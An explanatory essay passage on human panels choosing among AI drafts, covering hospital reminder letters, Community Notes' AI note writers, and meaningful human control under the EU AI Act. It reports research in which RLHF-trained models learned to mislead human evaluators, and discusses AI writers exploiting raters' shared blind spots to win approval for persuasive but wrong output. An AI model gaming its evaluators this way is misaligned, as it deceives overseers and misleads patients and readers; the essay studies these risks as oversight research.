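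| Gain of nine judges if no drafts are misleading | 0.67 | 1.16 | 1.53 | 1.85 |
| Gain of nine judges with misleading drafts | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.33 | −0.78 |

The gain peaks at about 16 drafts. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* when extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution. If the shared error is heavy-tailed and quality isn't, a long enough search will find the drafts with the most extreme errors.

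### Forecasting the gain from repeated ratings

*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) presents a way to estimate in advance how much quality will improve as someone optimizes a score harder. The method needs a set of items that several people have rated, and the score being optimized, which can be one person's ratings or an AI judge's.

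The method represents optimization as reweighting. Each item gets a weight that grows exponentially with its score, and a number *d* measures how far the weighted set has moved from the original one. (It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.) For small *d*,

gain in human-rated quality ≈ *A*√*d* + *Bd*

The coefficient *A* equals √2 × validity × the standard deviation of quality. For nine judges in version B, it is 0.93 before training and 0.61 after. *B* describes how the curve bends, and is zero if everything is normally distributed, as in the hospital example. A negative *B* means the gain starts to level off, which happens when items with extreme scores tend to be worse than average. *B* also includes a correction for lopsided scores.

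Averaging the scores of more judges raises *A* if their errors are independent, but Choi and colleagues prove that *B* need not improve. Suppose version A's drafts include a few very bad ones, so that quality has a skewness of −1, and the judges' errors are symmetric. Going from one judge to nine then raises *A* from 0.63 to 1.18 but lowers *B* from −0.17 to −0.37. At *d* = 0.10, the predicted gain still rises from 0.18 to 0.33.

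The data on 1,600 summaries show a similar contrast. When one expert's consistency ratings served as the score, *A* averaged 1.22 and *B* averaged −0.81. With crowd workers' ratings, the averages were 0.67 and −0.04. The experts' scores better predicted other experts' quality ratings, but the gain from optimizing them leveled off sooner.

To test the forecasts, the researchers estimated *A* and *B* from 30% of the items and predicted the gain on the other 70%. In most tests, one rater's scores were the target of optimization and the average of the other raters' scores counted as quality. In one test, the AI model GPT-4o supplied the scores. The results at *d* = 0.10, in each dataset's own rating units, were:

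| Items, and who supplied the score | Actual gain | Average error using *A* and *B* | Average error using *A* alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, one person | 0.215 | 0.017 | 0.031 |
| Summaries, GPT-4o | 0.068 | 0.012 | 0.017 |
| Translations, one person | 0.852 | 0.085 | 0.130 |
| Stories, one person | 0.333 | 0.015 | 0.016 |

A forecast based only on reliability was off by 0.088 on the summaries that people scored, about five times the full method's error. But simply fitting a curve to the calibration items worked about as well as the full method, so the formula helps explain the gain more than it improves the forecast.

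The researchers tested only gentle optimization, mostly up to *d* = 0.10. With normally distributed scores, optimizing to *d* = 0.10 raises the average score by 0.45 standard deviations, while picking the best of 16 raises it by 1.77 (*d* = 1.84). Even picking the better of two usually falls outside the tested range, so the hospital can't use the method to forecast what its panel will gain. The method is also unreliable when scores have heavy tails. After the researchers added extreme scores to 1% of the stories, their estimates of *B* were almost unrelated to the original ones.

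When the researchers trained a small language model on preferences, the gain was about half what reweighting would have produced at the same *d*. They measured quality with a second AI model instead of human raters.

The method's main weakness for a panel with shared errors is that it measures quality by other people's ratings. Applied to version B, it would estimate *A* for nine judges as 1.85, twice the true figure, because the other raters like warm openings too. After training, the estimate would rise to 3.06 while the true figure fell to 0.61. The hospital could avoid this by using measured attendance as the standard, since the formula does not require quality to be a rating.

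### More convincing without being more correct

The problem extends beyond letters. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *AI alignment is a human problem* that developers rely on human judgments at every stage of training AI to behave as people want. They count biased judgment among five bottlenecks in supervising AI. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and others, warns that distortions psychologists have studied for decades contaminate the feedback developers use.

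*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists possible sources of systematic error, including idiosyncratic assumptions, limited attention and moral blind spots. Training can exploit a blind spot that most people have, even if nobody intends it to. A jury whose members have different blind spots may be harder to exploit.

An early experiment showed the effect in ordinary RLHF. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people evaluate the output of small language models before and after training. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, after seeing the model's answer and argument. Ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. Nobody told either group which version of the model they were judging.

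| Task | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Evaluators' error rate before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, trained on general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Questions, trained on judgments of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases, so the answers did not improve enough on average to make up for the evaluators' extra mistakes. Only the two question-answering cases used feedback from people in training, because the training for programs used an automatic stand-in for the evaluators' usual checks.

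These evaluators worked alone, but the results also matter for panels. In the second row's experiment, on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, evaluators approved 41.0% of the answers before training and 65.1% after. Training therefore pushed their accuracy on wrong answers below the 50% that Condorcet's theorem requires. If every wrong answer were equally convincing and nine evaluators voted independently, the majority would have approved 29% of the wrong answers before training and 83% after.

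Wen and colleagues also reported figures that allow a rough estimate of how much error people share. Two evaluators' verdicts on programs correlated at 0.63, but a verdict correlated with correctness at only 0.49. If the evaluators' errors had been unrelated, their verdicts would have correlated at about 0.49<sup>2</sup> = 0.24. The formula for the error correlation gives about 0.5, so even an unlimited panel of such evaluators would be worth only about two independent judges. The estimate comes from a few students and one kind of task, but it suggests that people's errors about AI output can be as strongly correlated as those of some AI judges.

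The short time limits probably contributed to these mistakes, but later work shows that more time does not always prevent them. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, asked 106 freelancers two-choice questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. The participants saw answers from a 2023 version of GPT-4 and were more confident in them after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Half of the participants also received research guidance from the model, which gave no overall advantage.

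In a preliminary experiment with an older model, people who could question the model freely were right 69% of the time, while the model alone was right 75% of the time. Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed an earlier study in which people working with a model had outperformed either alone. They suggest that participants often answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. If all nine members of a panel do that, they will all make the model's mistakes on the hard questions.

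*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) concludes that people's approval is not enough to train AI on tasks that are hard to check. It names two alternatives. Developers can train AI on tasks that people can check and rely on the results carrying over to harder ones, or they can improve the judgments, for example by breaking a hard task into easier parts. The hospital's judges could check whether a letter states the date and the clinic's address much more reliably than they could predict attendance.

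### Defenses and their costs

One defense is to have the choice made by fresh judges, whose approvals were never used to train the AI. To see how much this helps, suppose that two thirds of each judge's individual error variance comes from a lasting personal taste. The AI has learned both the original panel's average taste and the liking for warm openings, and training has quadrupled the variance of each. Outsiders share a different error, with a variance of 1, that the AI hasn't learned.

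| Who chooses from the trained AI's 16 drafts | Selection gain |
|---|---|
| The nine judges whose approvals trained it | 0.72 |
| Nine fresh colleagues who also like warm openings | 0.76 |
| Five such colleagues and four outsiders | 1.06 |
| Nine outsiders | 1.16 |

Adding the original judges' colleagues to the panel hardly helps, because they make the same mistake that the AI has learned to exploit. Adding outsiders restores the original gain from pooling, as long as they make different mistakes.

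Fresh judges can also serve as an *audit panel*, which measures the AI's progress without influencing it. Suppose the regular panel's average score for new drafts rises by 2 points over a year, but the audit panel's rises by only 0.5. Most of the improvement then reflects the regular panel's own tastes. If both rise by 2 points, the drafts may be better or both panels may share an error. Nine auditors need 144 readings to score a set of 16 drafts, and the hospital can't use any of those readings for training. If the hospital repeatedly uses the audit panel's scores to decide which version of the AI to keep, the hospital starts selecting for that panel's errors too.

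Only outcomes can reveal an error that both panels share. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025), a framework for monitoring AI output that experts review, uses later outcomes as its main test because experts who see a low automatic score may overrule the AI due to the score, so their decisions aren't independent evidence. According to the paper, experts also look harder at high-stakes cases, so the hospital should pick the letters it audits at random.

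Outcome audits can be slow and expensive. In the example, training the AI lowers attendance from the nine judges' chosen letter by 0.8 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, the hospital would have to send letters from the old version of the AI to about 41,000 patients and letters from the new version to another 41,000, which is eight years' worth of reminders in total. Several hospitals could share the work. Attendance is also an incomplete measure, as the near-copies that left out the line about blood thinners showed.

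Rotating the judges who provide the training feedback makes their personal tastes harder for the AI to learn. In the example, this can raise the gain from 0.72 to 0.76 at most, because rotation doesn't remove the judges' liking for warm openings. Each new judge also has to learn the task, and the hospital loses the long records it would need to weight judges by accuracy. Rotation is easier for a platform with many volunteers, such as X's Community Notes, than for a hospital with nine willing readers.

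Weaker optimization can mean less training or less selection. If the hospital stops training when the shared error's variance has reached 2 instead of 4, the gain from using nine judges is 0.97 instead of 0.76, but the hospital gives up whatever further training would have added to the average draft. Reading four drafts instead of 16 cuts the gain from 0.76 to 0.45 if everything is normally distributed, so it makes sense only when the hospital suspects rare, extreme errors or a conflict between quality and appeal. When a score fails their checks, Choi and colleagues advise optimizing it less, testing the planned selection directly or not using the score.

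If the hospital knows that the opening is what misleads its judges, it can also give all 16 drafts the same opening before anyone reads them. If the opening were the only source of shared error, nine judges would then gain 1.53, more than they did before training. But the AI may then learn to win their approval with some other feature.

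## Community Notes, where volunteers choose among notes written by AI

Community Notes, the fact-checking program of the social network X, is probably the largest working example of people selecting among AI proposals. Contributors write short notes that correct posts or add context, and other contributors rate them. A formula then uses the ratings to determine which notes X shows to every user under the post. The program began in January 2021 as Birdwatch. Since September 2025, AI programs have also been able to propose notes, but only people can rate them.

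Unlike the hospital's nine judges, who each read all 16 drafts, X's volunteers choose which notes to rate, and each rates only a tiny share of them. The formula therefore has to correct for who happened to rate each note.

### How the formula scores a note

A rating counts as 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The formula comes from Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, and predicts each rating from four terms:

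predicted rating = baseline + rater's leniency + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint) + note's helpfulness

In symbols, *r<sub>un</sub>* = *μ* + *i<sub>u</sub>* + *f<sub>u</sub>f<sub>n</sub>* + *i<sub>n</sub>* for rater *u* and note *n*. The baseline *μ* is how readily raters approve notes in general, and the leniency *i<sub>u</sub>* is how much more readily a particular rater approves them. The hospital could ignore leniency because every judge scored every draft, but a note on X might do well only because lenient people rated it.

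The viewpoints come from patterns in the ratings. Raters who like the same notes get similar numbers, and each note gets a number close to those of the raters who like it. If a rater's number and a note's number have the same sign, their product is positive and the predicted rating is higher. The formula uses no information about politics, but in practice raters on the left get negative numbers and raters on the right get positive ones.

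A note's helpfulness is the part of its approval that the other three terms don't explain. A computer finds the values of the four terms that best fit all the ratings. In the 2022 version, X published a note if its helpfulness was at least 0.40 and labeled it unhelpful at −0.08 or below. Notes in between stayed undecided.

Suppose 50 people rate two notes. Forty-five are on the left, with a viewpoint of −1, and five are on the right, with a viewpoint of +1. The baseline is 0.3 and everyone is equally lenient.

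| | Approval on the left | Approval on the right | Overall approval | Note's viewpoint | Note's helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 100% | 0% | 90% | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Note B | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.5 |

For note A, the formula predicts 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for a rater on the left and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for one on the right, which matches the ratings. Birdwatch's original rule required 84% approval, so it would have published A but not B. The new formula does the opposite, because it attributes much of A's popularity to the large number of left-leaning raters.

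Now suppose note B is false. It cites a respectable source that doesn't support its claim, and 80% of raters on each side like it without checking the source. Its ratings match those of an equally popular true note, so B still scores 0.5. The viewpoint term removes only errors that divide the raters, so the helpfulness number reflects errors shared by the left and the right as well as the note's quality.

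The model from the hospital example shows how much this matters. Suppose quality, viewpoint error (which divides the two sides) and shared error (which both sides make) each have a variance of 1. With unlimited raters, 90% of them on the left, a plain average has a validity of 0.62. Removing the viewpoint error raises validity to 0.71, the same ceiling as in version B. If there were no shared error, removing the viewpoint error would raise it to 1.

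Requiring agreement across viewpoints can also keep accurate notes off the platform. Note A may be entirely correct about something that people on the right don't want to hear.

#### Safeguards and a test

The formula is fitted with a penalty on large numbers, which is five times as heavy for helpfulness, leniency and the baseline as for viewpoints. Ratings are therefore attributed to viewpoints where possible, and a note scores high only if people with different viewpoints like it. The penalty also pulls the scores of notes with few ratings toward zero.

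The 2022 version of Community Notes ran the calculation twice, and after the first run it dropped raters whose early ratings had matched the provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time. Together with a similar check on people's own notes, this removed about half of the raters. The filter keeps out careless and malicious raters, but it would also remove a person who regularly noticed errors that both sides missed.

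Wojcik and colleagues tested the formula in surveys of Twitter (now X) users. In December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by this type of formula were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes that met the 84% rule, the figure was 22%. In a second survey in April 2022, the figure for the formula was 26%. The 41% may be too high, because the researchers used that survey to pick the formula, and the 26% may be too low, because the second survey included notes that scored too low to be published. Both surveys measured whether notes changed readers' minds, which a persuasive false note could also do.

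### How AI came to write half of the published notes

The share of published notes written by AI grew quickly. By mid-November 2025, one AI writer, with the randomly generated name Zesty Walnut Grackle, had published 1,143 notes in eleven weeks, more than any other contributor, according to Mantzarlis's *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (2025). R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* reports that AI programs wrote 7.4% of proposed notes and 13.9% of published ones from September 2025 to March 2026. In the first three weeks of May 2026, Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, counted eight AI contributors that wrote 50.3% of the published notes.

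Indicator described the people behind these accounts as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. But the largest AI writer belongs to X itself. X's own team describes it in Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, with these figures for June 2–29, 2026:

| | X's AI writer | All other writers, human and AI |
|---|---|---|
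| Proposed notes | 41% | 59% |
| Published notes | 52% | 48% |
| Views of published notes | 55% | 45% |
| Ratings used | 22% | 78% |

Notes by X's AI writer were about 1.6 times as likely to be published as notes by other writers. It also had almost four times as many notes published per rating as the others did. By September 2026, X was publishing 86% more notes a day than before the first AI writer joined.

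Among posts with a published note, 42% had no note proposed by a person, and 30% had none proposed by an AI. Miller and colleagues interpret the 42% as a sign that people saw the AI's note and felt no need for another, but some of those posts may never have attracted a human writer.

### From a post to a published note

Suppose someone posts an old photograph of a flood and claims that it was taken yesterday. A reader replies by asking Grok, X's chatbot, whether this is true. That question can put the post into the largest of the four feeds that X offers to AI writers. The smaller feeds contain posts with stronger signs that users want a note. X's own writer then works through these steps:

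1. A first model predicts whether the post will ever have a published note, based on its content, its author and how users have responded. It drops posts with poor prospects.
2. Two versions of Grok research the claim. Each can decline to write or produce up to three drafts. One version has had extra training on what raters found helpful in the past.
3. Another model picks the best draft from each version. It learned from past ratings to favor notes that address the claim and avoid opinion.
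4. Three further models can reject a draft. One predicts whether raters will approve it. The second compares it with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures. The third looks at screenshots of the sources, for example to check that a cited page shows the same flood photograph.
5. The writer submits a surviving note, and volunteers rate it under the same rules as a note by a person.
6. Once three ratings are in, a model checks every minute whether the note still has a realistic chance. If it doesn't, the writer deletes it.

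In June, the largest feed produced these results:

| | Posts | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| In the feed | 682,889 | – |
| Passed the first model | 116,649 | 17.1% |
| Had at least one draft | 76,787 | 66% |
| Had a submitted note | 8,981 | 11.7% |
| Had a published note from X's writer | 946 | 10.5% |

Models therefore rejected 88% of the posts with drafts before any volunteer saw a note. If both versions of Grok had written three drafts for each post, about one draft in 50 would have reached the volunteers. The volunteers then approved a note on about one in ten of the remaining posts, a reduction similar to that of the models' last step.

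The volunteers' task also differs from that of the hospital's judges. Volunteers usually see only one of the six drafts and decide whether it is helpful, so the models do most of the choosing between drafts. People influence those earlier steps indirectly, because users' requests fill the feeds and past ratings train the models. They can also write a competing note.

The first model can be checked because people can write notes on any post. The largest feed contained 73.4% of the posts on which a human-written note succeeded, and the first model's filtering reduced that share to 55.8%. So the model dropped about a quarter of the posts in the feed that people went on to correct successfully. No similar figure exists for the drafts that the later models rejected, because no volunteer rated them. X could obtain one by submitting a small random sample of those drafts.

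Several of these models predict what raters will approve, so an error that raters of all viewpoints share can affect the selection several times before the vote. X also rewards every AI writer for winning approval, by raising its daily submission limit as its success rate rises. The success rate is the writer's published notes minus its rejected ones, divided by all its notes. A writer with a rate of 10% may submit up to 50 notes a day, and one with a rate of 20% may submit up to 500.

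Deleting a note after three ratings saves volunteers' time, and the model's certainty threshold is higher at that stage than later. If 80% of all raters would approve a note, three typical raters would all reject it less than 1% of the time, but the first three people to find a note may not be typical.

### What happens to the notes that don't appear

A note may go unpublished because too few volunteers rated it, rather than because they rejected it. In practice, a note needs about ten ratings before X will publish it and about five before X will label it unhelpful. Miller and colleagues report that 54% of undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings.

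Outright rejection is rare. In the R Street Institute's data, volunteers' ratings led to an "unhelpful" verdict on 2.3% of AI notes and 4.1% of human ones, while 71.5% and 79.5% stayed undecided. Of the roughly 22,500 undecided AI notes, R Street counted 7,040 that lacked ratings and attributed the rest to a filter that can leave a note undecided despite plenty of ratings if its support comes mostly from one side. The share lacking ratings is smaller than X's 54%, though the two counts cover different periods and sets of notes and define the shortage differently.

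R Street estimates that 6,193 of the 7,040 notes would have been published with enough ratings, because 88.8% of the AI notes that reached a verdict succeeded. This estimate is probably too high. Notes that attract ratings may differ from notes that don't, and volunteers can skip notes they find useless, so a lack of ratings can be a mild form of rejection.

### Whether approved notes are accurate

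In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) tested their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. They compared these with 1,332 human-written notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

After adjusting for differences between individual raters and notes, Li and Bakker found that raters in the political center scored AI notes 0.098 higher than human notes on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference was 0.095 on the left and only 0.012 on the right. The AI notes therefore had broad appeal, but the evidence that right-leaning raters favored them is weak. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the ratings tied 71% of the time.

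X nevertheless published only 13.1% of the AI notes, compared with 18.0% of the human ones. AI writers had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so their notes usually came later and received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human ones (0.21 vs. 0.18).

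R Street, by contrast, found that 18.0% of AI notes were published, compared with 8.9% of human ones. The human rate is probably lower because it covers all notes by people, including those on obscure posts that few saw, while AI writers work from posts that users have already questioned. Neither publication rate is a reliable measure of how well an AI writes.

These figures don't measure whether the notes are true. Raters can give reasons for their ratings, and those who found fault marked AI notes as incorrect about as often as human ones (24.0% against 22.6%). They called AI notes unnecessary more often (36.6% against 25.7%), frequently because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally. The AI also cited outlets with better reputations for accuracy, but a note can misreport a good source, and raters who don't open the link won't notice.

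Miller and colleagues cite an outside study of accuracy, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2024 by Matthew Allen and colleagues, which found that 97% of the notes examined about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. This is good evidence that the program can produce accurate notes on a subject with authoritative sources. But the study predates the AI writers, so it can't show whether notes are still as accurate when programs select drafts for approval. A similar check today would have experts assess a random sample of published AI notes without knowing how people had rated them.

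### Notes that people help to revise

In February 2026, X began letting people help revise an AI's draft, not just accept or ignore it. An experienced contributor flags a post, Grok drafts a "collaborative note", and volunteers rate it and suggest changes. Grok then either writes a new version or leaves the note as it is. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers all 19,146 versions written up to May 5, along with 211,850 ratings and suggestions.

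The most common type of suggestion, at 40%, disputed a factual claim. Another 21% concerned whether the post needed a note at all, and 5% objected to the use of AI. Grok adopted 38% of the criticisms of sources but only about 1% of the suggestions that expressed a value judgment.

The final versions scored higher than the first drafts on average, and notes with more revisions improved more. Suggestions that disputed a claim were associated with larger improvements, and suggestions from people with extreme viewpoints with smaller ones. These patterns come from only 285 revisions for which the researchers had scores before and after. Different people often rated the successive versions, so the patterns don't prove that the suggestions caused the improvement.

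Even so, only 1.8% of collaborative notes were published, compared with 14.1% of notes by AI alone and 9.0% of notes by people alone. The main obstacle seems to have been a shortage of volunteers. A collaborative note had a median of five raters across all its versions, about half as many as a note needs in practice. Only 41% of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second, so each revision lost much of the evidence from the previous version. De and colleagues suggest carrying ratings over from one version to the next, using ratings from people who rated both to estimate how opinion has shifted.

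The people who took part had rated an average of 936 notes each, against 252 for raters of other notes, and their viewpoints were more polarized. Asking volunteers for more detailed work may therefore leave the choice to a smaller and less representative group. But 76.5% of the posts with a collaborative note had no other proposed note, so the comparison may partly reflect harder or less popular posts.

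### The case for keeping the rating human

Shortly before X admitted AI writers, Li, De and colleagues (2025) argued in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* that people and AI should both write notes while only people rate them. Three members of X's staff co-wrote the paper with Li, Bakker and two of the researchers who later studied collaborative notes, so the outside studies are not entirely independent of the company.

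Their central claim is that people's trust in Community Notes depends much more on who evaluates the notes than on who drafts them. An AI can research a claim and summarize the evidence much faster than volunteers can, but people remain better placed to judge breaking news, specialist subjects and how readers will understand a post. If all notes compete under the same rules, an AI's note appears only when people with different viewpoints find it helpful.

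Li and colleagues also propose training AI writers on the ratings. A model would predict how different types of raters would respond to a draft, calculate the resulting helpfulness score, and reward the AI for raising it. This improves on training for simple popularity because the AI would gain little by flattering one side, though it could still win undeserved approval by misleading both sides at once.

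They recognize the danger that an AI pursuing helpfulness scores could become very good at writing notes that are persuasive, apparently neutral and wrong. They also warn that AI notes could converge on one bland style and that a flood of notes could overwhelm the raters. For the first problem, they suggest giving raters one AI that argues against each note and another that argues for it. For the others, they suggest rewarding originality and grouping near-identical notes before anyone rates them.

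The R Street Institute proposes letting AI programs rate notes too, with less weight than people and a mix of simulated viewpoints. X's AI note writer already includes something similar, a model that predicts raters' verdicts and can stop a draft. An AI rater in the public system would at least leave a visible record of its ratings. But AI raters trained on past human ratings would repeat the errors those human raters shared, and would cast far more votes.

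Because a few writers dominate, there is another source of shared error. When hundreds of people write notes, each person's blind spots affect only a few of them, but a blind spot in X's AI writer can affect half of all published notes. Raters may not catch the error if they check a claim by asking Grok, which also wrote the note. Indicator objects that the languages and topics the AI contributors cover depend on how their operators set them up. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, replied that the growing number of published AI notes shows that people value them.

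Li and colleagues also worried that AI writers might discourage human ones. R Street found no sign of this up to March 2026, with people still proposing between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month. But AI programs wrote only 12.7% of the notes that March, and by June X's AI writer alone was proposing 41%.

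## Whether a panel gives people control over the outcome

Volunteers decide which Community Notes appear on X, but models discard most of the AI's drafts before any volunteer sees them. Similarly, the hospital's nine judges can pick any of the 16 letters, but an AI wrote them all, and the judges may have no say in what it writes.

### What counts as control

The phrase *meaningful human control* comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Keeping a person "in the loop" proved too weak a standard, because that person may only press a button whenever a light comes on. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two stricter conditions and also applied them to civilian systems such as self-driving cars.

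Under the *tracking* condition, the system must respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts, so that it would have behaved differently if either had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate failure with an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. It did well on its test pictures but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The judges in version B have a milder form of this problem, since their choice depends partly on how warmly a letter opens.

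The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Then nobody meets both requirements, which leaves a *responsibility gap*, a situation in which no one is morally responsible. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, describes avoiding such gaps as the point of meaningful human control.

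The hospital could easily create the same gap. The company that supplies the AI may know that the model has learned to imitate letters the judges like, but leave the decision to the hospital. The outpatient manager then approves the winning letter, believing that nine independent readers have checked it.

Neither condition requires a person to approve every output, because a system can follow the reasons of its designers or of lawmakers instead of its operator's. Control also doesn't guarantee a good result. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is in control and deserves the blame. The quality of the letters therefore doesn't show whether the panel or the hospital is in control.

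### Choosing, rejecting and shaping

People can control what an AI system produces in three ways. They can choose among its proposals, reject all of them, or shape what it proposes, for example by writing the request or deciding how developers train the model. Making a panel more reliable strengthens only people's control over the choice among proposals.

A panel can only choose among the drafts it is given, which limits its control over the outcome. In version A, nine judges pick a letter that brings in 2.9 percentage points more patients than a random draft, and a perfect judge would gain 3.5 points. If someone changes the AI's instructions and the average draft becomes four points worse, even a perfect judge can't make up the loss. If every draft threatens patients with a fee, no method of choosing will produce a letter without that threat.

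Being able to reject a set of proposals can improve the outcome more than adding judges. Suppose the average quality of a set varies between requests with a standard deviation of 1. A hospital that can recognize a below-average set and replace it once gains 0.40 on average, while going from three judges to nine in version A adds 0.31.

Recognizing a bad set is harder than choosing within one. A manager who overrates all 16 letters equally still picks the same letter, but she may accept a set that she should have sent back. Averaging across judges doesn't fix this if they are all too optimistic, because it only removes differences in harshness. The hospital can avoid the problem by including its current letter, unlabeled, among the drafts and sending the set back if the current letter wins. This adds nine readings. In version A, a current letter exactly as good as the average draft will win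 only about 1% of the time, so the hospital will rarely send back a typical set by mistake.

Even a panel that judges sets of proposals accurately can reject a set only if the hospital gives it that power and refusing is practical. Judges who meet the afternoon before the letters go out will probably accept something.

### Arguments that a panel restores control

One argument for panels is that their choices reflect stable human standards. A lone manager's choice depends heavily on how tired she was and what she misread. If a second panel would make much the same choice as the first, the choice must depend on something people have in common.

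Two panels may agree because they share a mistake. The next table shows how often two panels of nine judges would prefer the same draft from a random pair, and how often one panel would prefer the better draft.

| Panel of nine | Second panel agrees | Panel prefers the better draft |
|---|---|---|
| Version A (no shared error) | 74% | 81% |
| Version B (all overrate warm openings) | 83% | 73% |
| Version B, after the AI has trained on approvals | 89% | 64% |
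| Version A, near-copies | 53% | 59% |

High agreement shows that the panel's choice isn't mostly noise, but not that the panel is responding to the reasons the hospital created it.

A panel is also harder to capture than one person. Suppose the AI's supplier has a one-in-ten chance of winning over any given employee through flattery or gifts. If one manager chooses between two drafts, the supplier has a one-in-ten chance of controlling the choice. If nine judges vote and the supplier has to win over five of them separately, its chance falls to about one in 1,100.

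A panel is also harder to wear down with repeated proposals. If a manager wrongly accepts one bad letter in ten and receives another bad letter after each refusal, the chance of accepting one within ten attempts is 65%. For a majority vote of nine such judges, the chance would be less than 1% if their errors were independent.

A panel of nine protects the hospital against a supplier who has to approach judges one at a time. It gives much weaker protection against an AI trained on the panel's approvals, because all nine judges read the same appealing sentence. If one bad letter in 20 misleads nearly everybody, an AI that submits ten bad letters will get at least one approved about 40% of the time. Adding judges won't help, so the hospital would do better to limit the number of attempts.

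The last argument for panels is that they leave a record of dissent. If the deputy objected to the fee warning and gave his reasons, a patient who complains can cite them, and the hospital can check them first if attendance falls. A manager who decides alone usually leaves no record of any doubts. But a single low score hardly changes an average, so a recorded objection gives people control only if someone has to answer it before the letter goes out.

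### Arguments that it doesn't

The most serious objection is that whoever chooses the options has already made much of the decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a well-known example in which a captain tells a man named Jim to choose one prisoner to be shot, and will have them all shot if he refuses. Following the philosopher Frances Kamm, they hold responsible for the threat the captain, who created Jim's options. A panel that must send one of 16 objectionable letters is in a milder version of Jim's position. Its members choose which letter to send, but they didn't decide that patients should receive a letter of that kind.

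But people often choose from menus that others wrote. Managers pick from options that their staff prepare, and nobody concludes that the staff are in charge. Under the tracking condition, an AI's menu can be under human control if somebody shaped it to serve the hospital's reasons. The hospital can also usually reject the whole menu with tolerable consequences, which Jim could not do. The objection therefore succeeds when the panel can't reject the menu and nobody at the hospital wrote the request or understands how the AI responds to it.

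Judges can find out whether the panel may refuse a set of proposals before they agree to serve. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a pilot should check before a flight whether the cockpit's automatic systems will let him do what he may need to do. If he could have checked and didn't, he shares the blame when the systems later stop him. They add that designers have a duty to make such checks practical. A judge who never asks about refusal is in much the same position as a pilot who didn't check.

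A second objection is that pooling does not remove errors that the judges share. If the AI knows nothing about the judges, these errors are not a loss of control, because people are responsible for their honest misjudgments. For example, if the staff choose a letter because they like its warmth, the choice reflects their own reasons, even if another letter would have brought in more patients.

The case that a panel gives people control is weaker once the AI has learned what wins approval. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare systems that fail the tracing condition to a person acting under subliminal persuasion or indoctrination, whose behavior responds to someone's reasons but not to their own. With the trained AI, there may not even be a manipulator. The letters may have become warmer without anyone at the hospital or the supplier wanting that, so the winning letter may reflect nobody's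 reasons.

A third objection is that the panel has almost nothing to decide when the proposals are near-copies. People lose little by not controlling the differences between equally good letters. But all 16 letters share a tone, a length and a fee warning that were fixed before the judges met, and the judges can change these only through the powers to reject and to shape.

### A law that requires two people

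The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, and it already requires a small panel for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera feed against a database. Under Article 14(5), as given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, an organization may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

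*Recital 73*, in the Act's preamble, gives the serious consequences of a false match as the reason for requiring two people to check. It also limits the burden of doing so. The two people may work for the same organization, one of them may be the system's operator, and it can be enough for the system to log their separate checks automatically.

The rule has a wide exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can deprive someone of their liberty. Systems used in these fields are exempt if the requirement is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

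The rule also does not apply to anyone yet. It was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed the date to December 2, 2027, for this class of system. According to its preamble, the reason was delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Systems already on the market by the new date are exempt until their design changes significantly, and the exemption also covers new units of the same model. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the design has not changed.

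Under Article 14(5), the two checkers can reject a match, but they don't choose among candidates, and they don't decide who is in the database or how similar two faces must be to count as a match. They also can't tell when the system has failed to identify someone, because no match reaches them.

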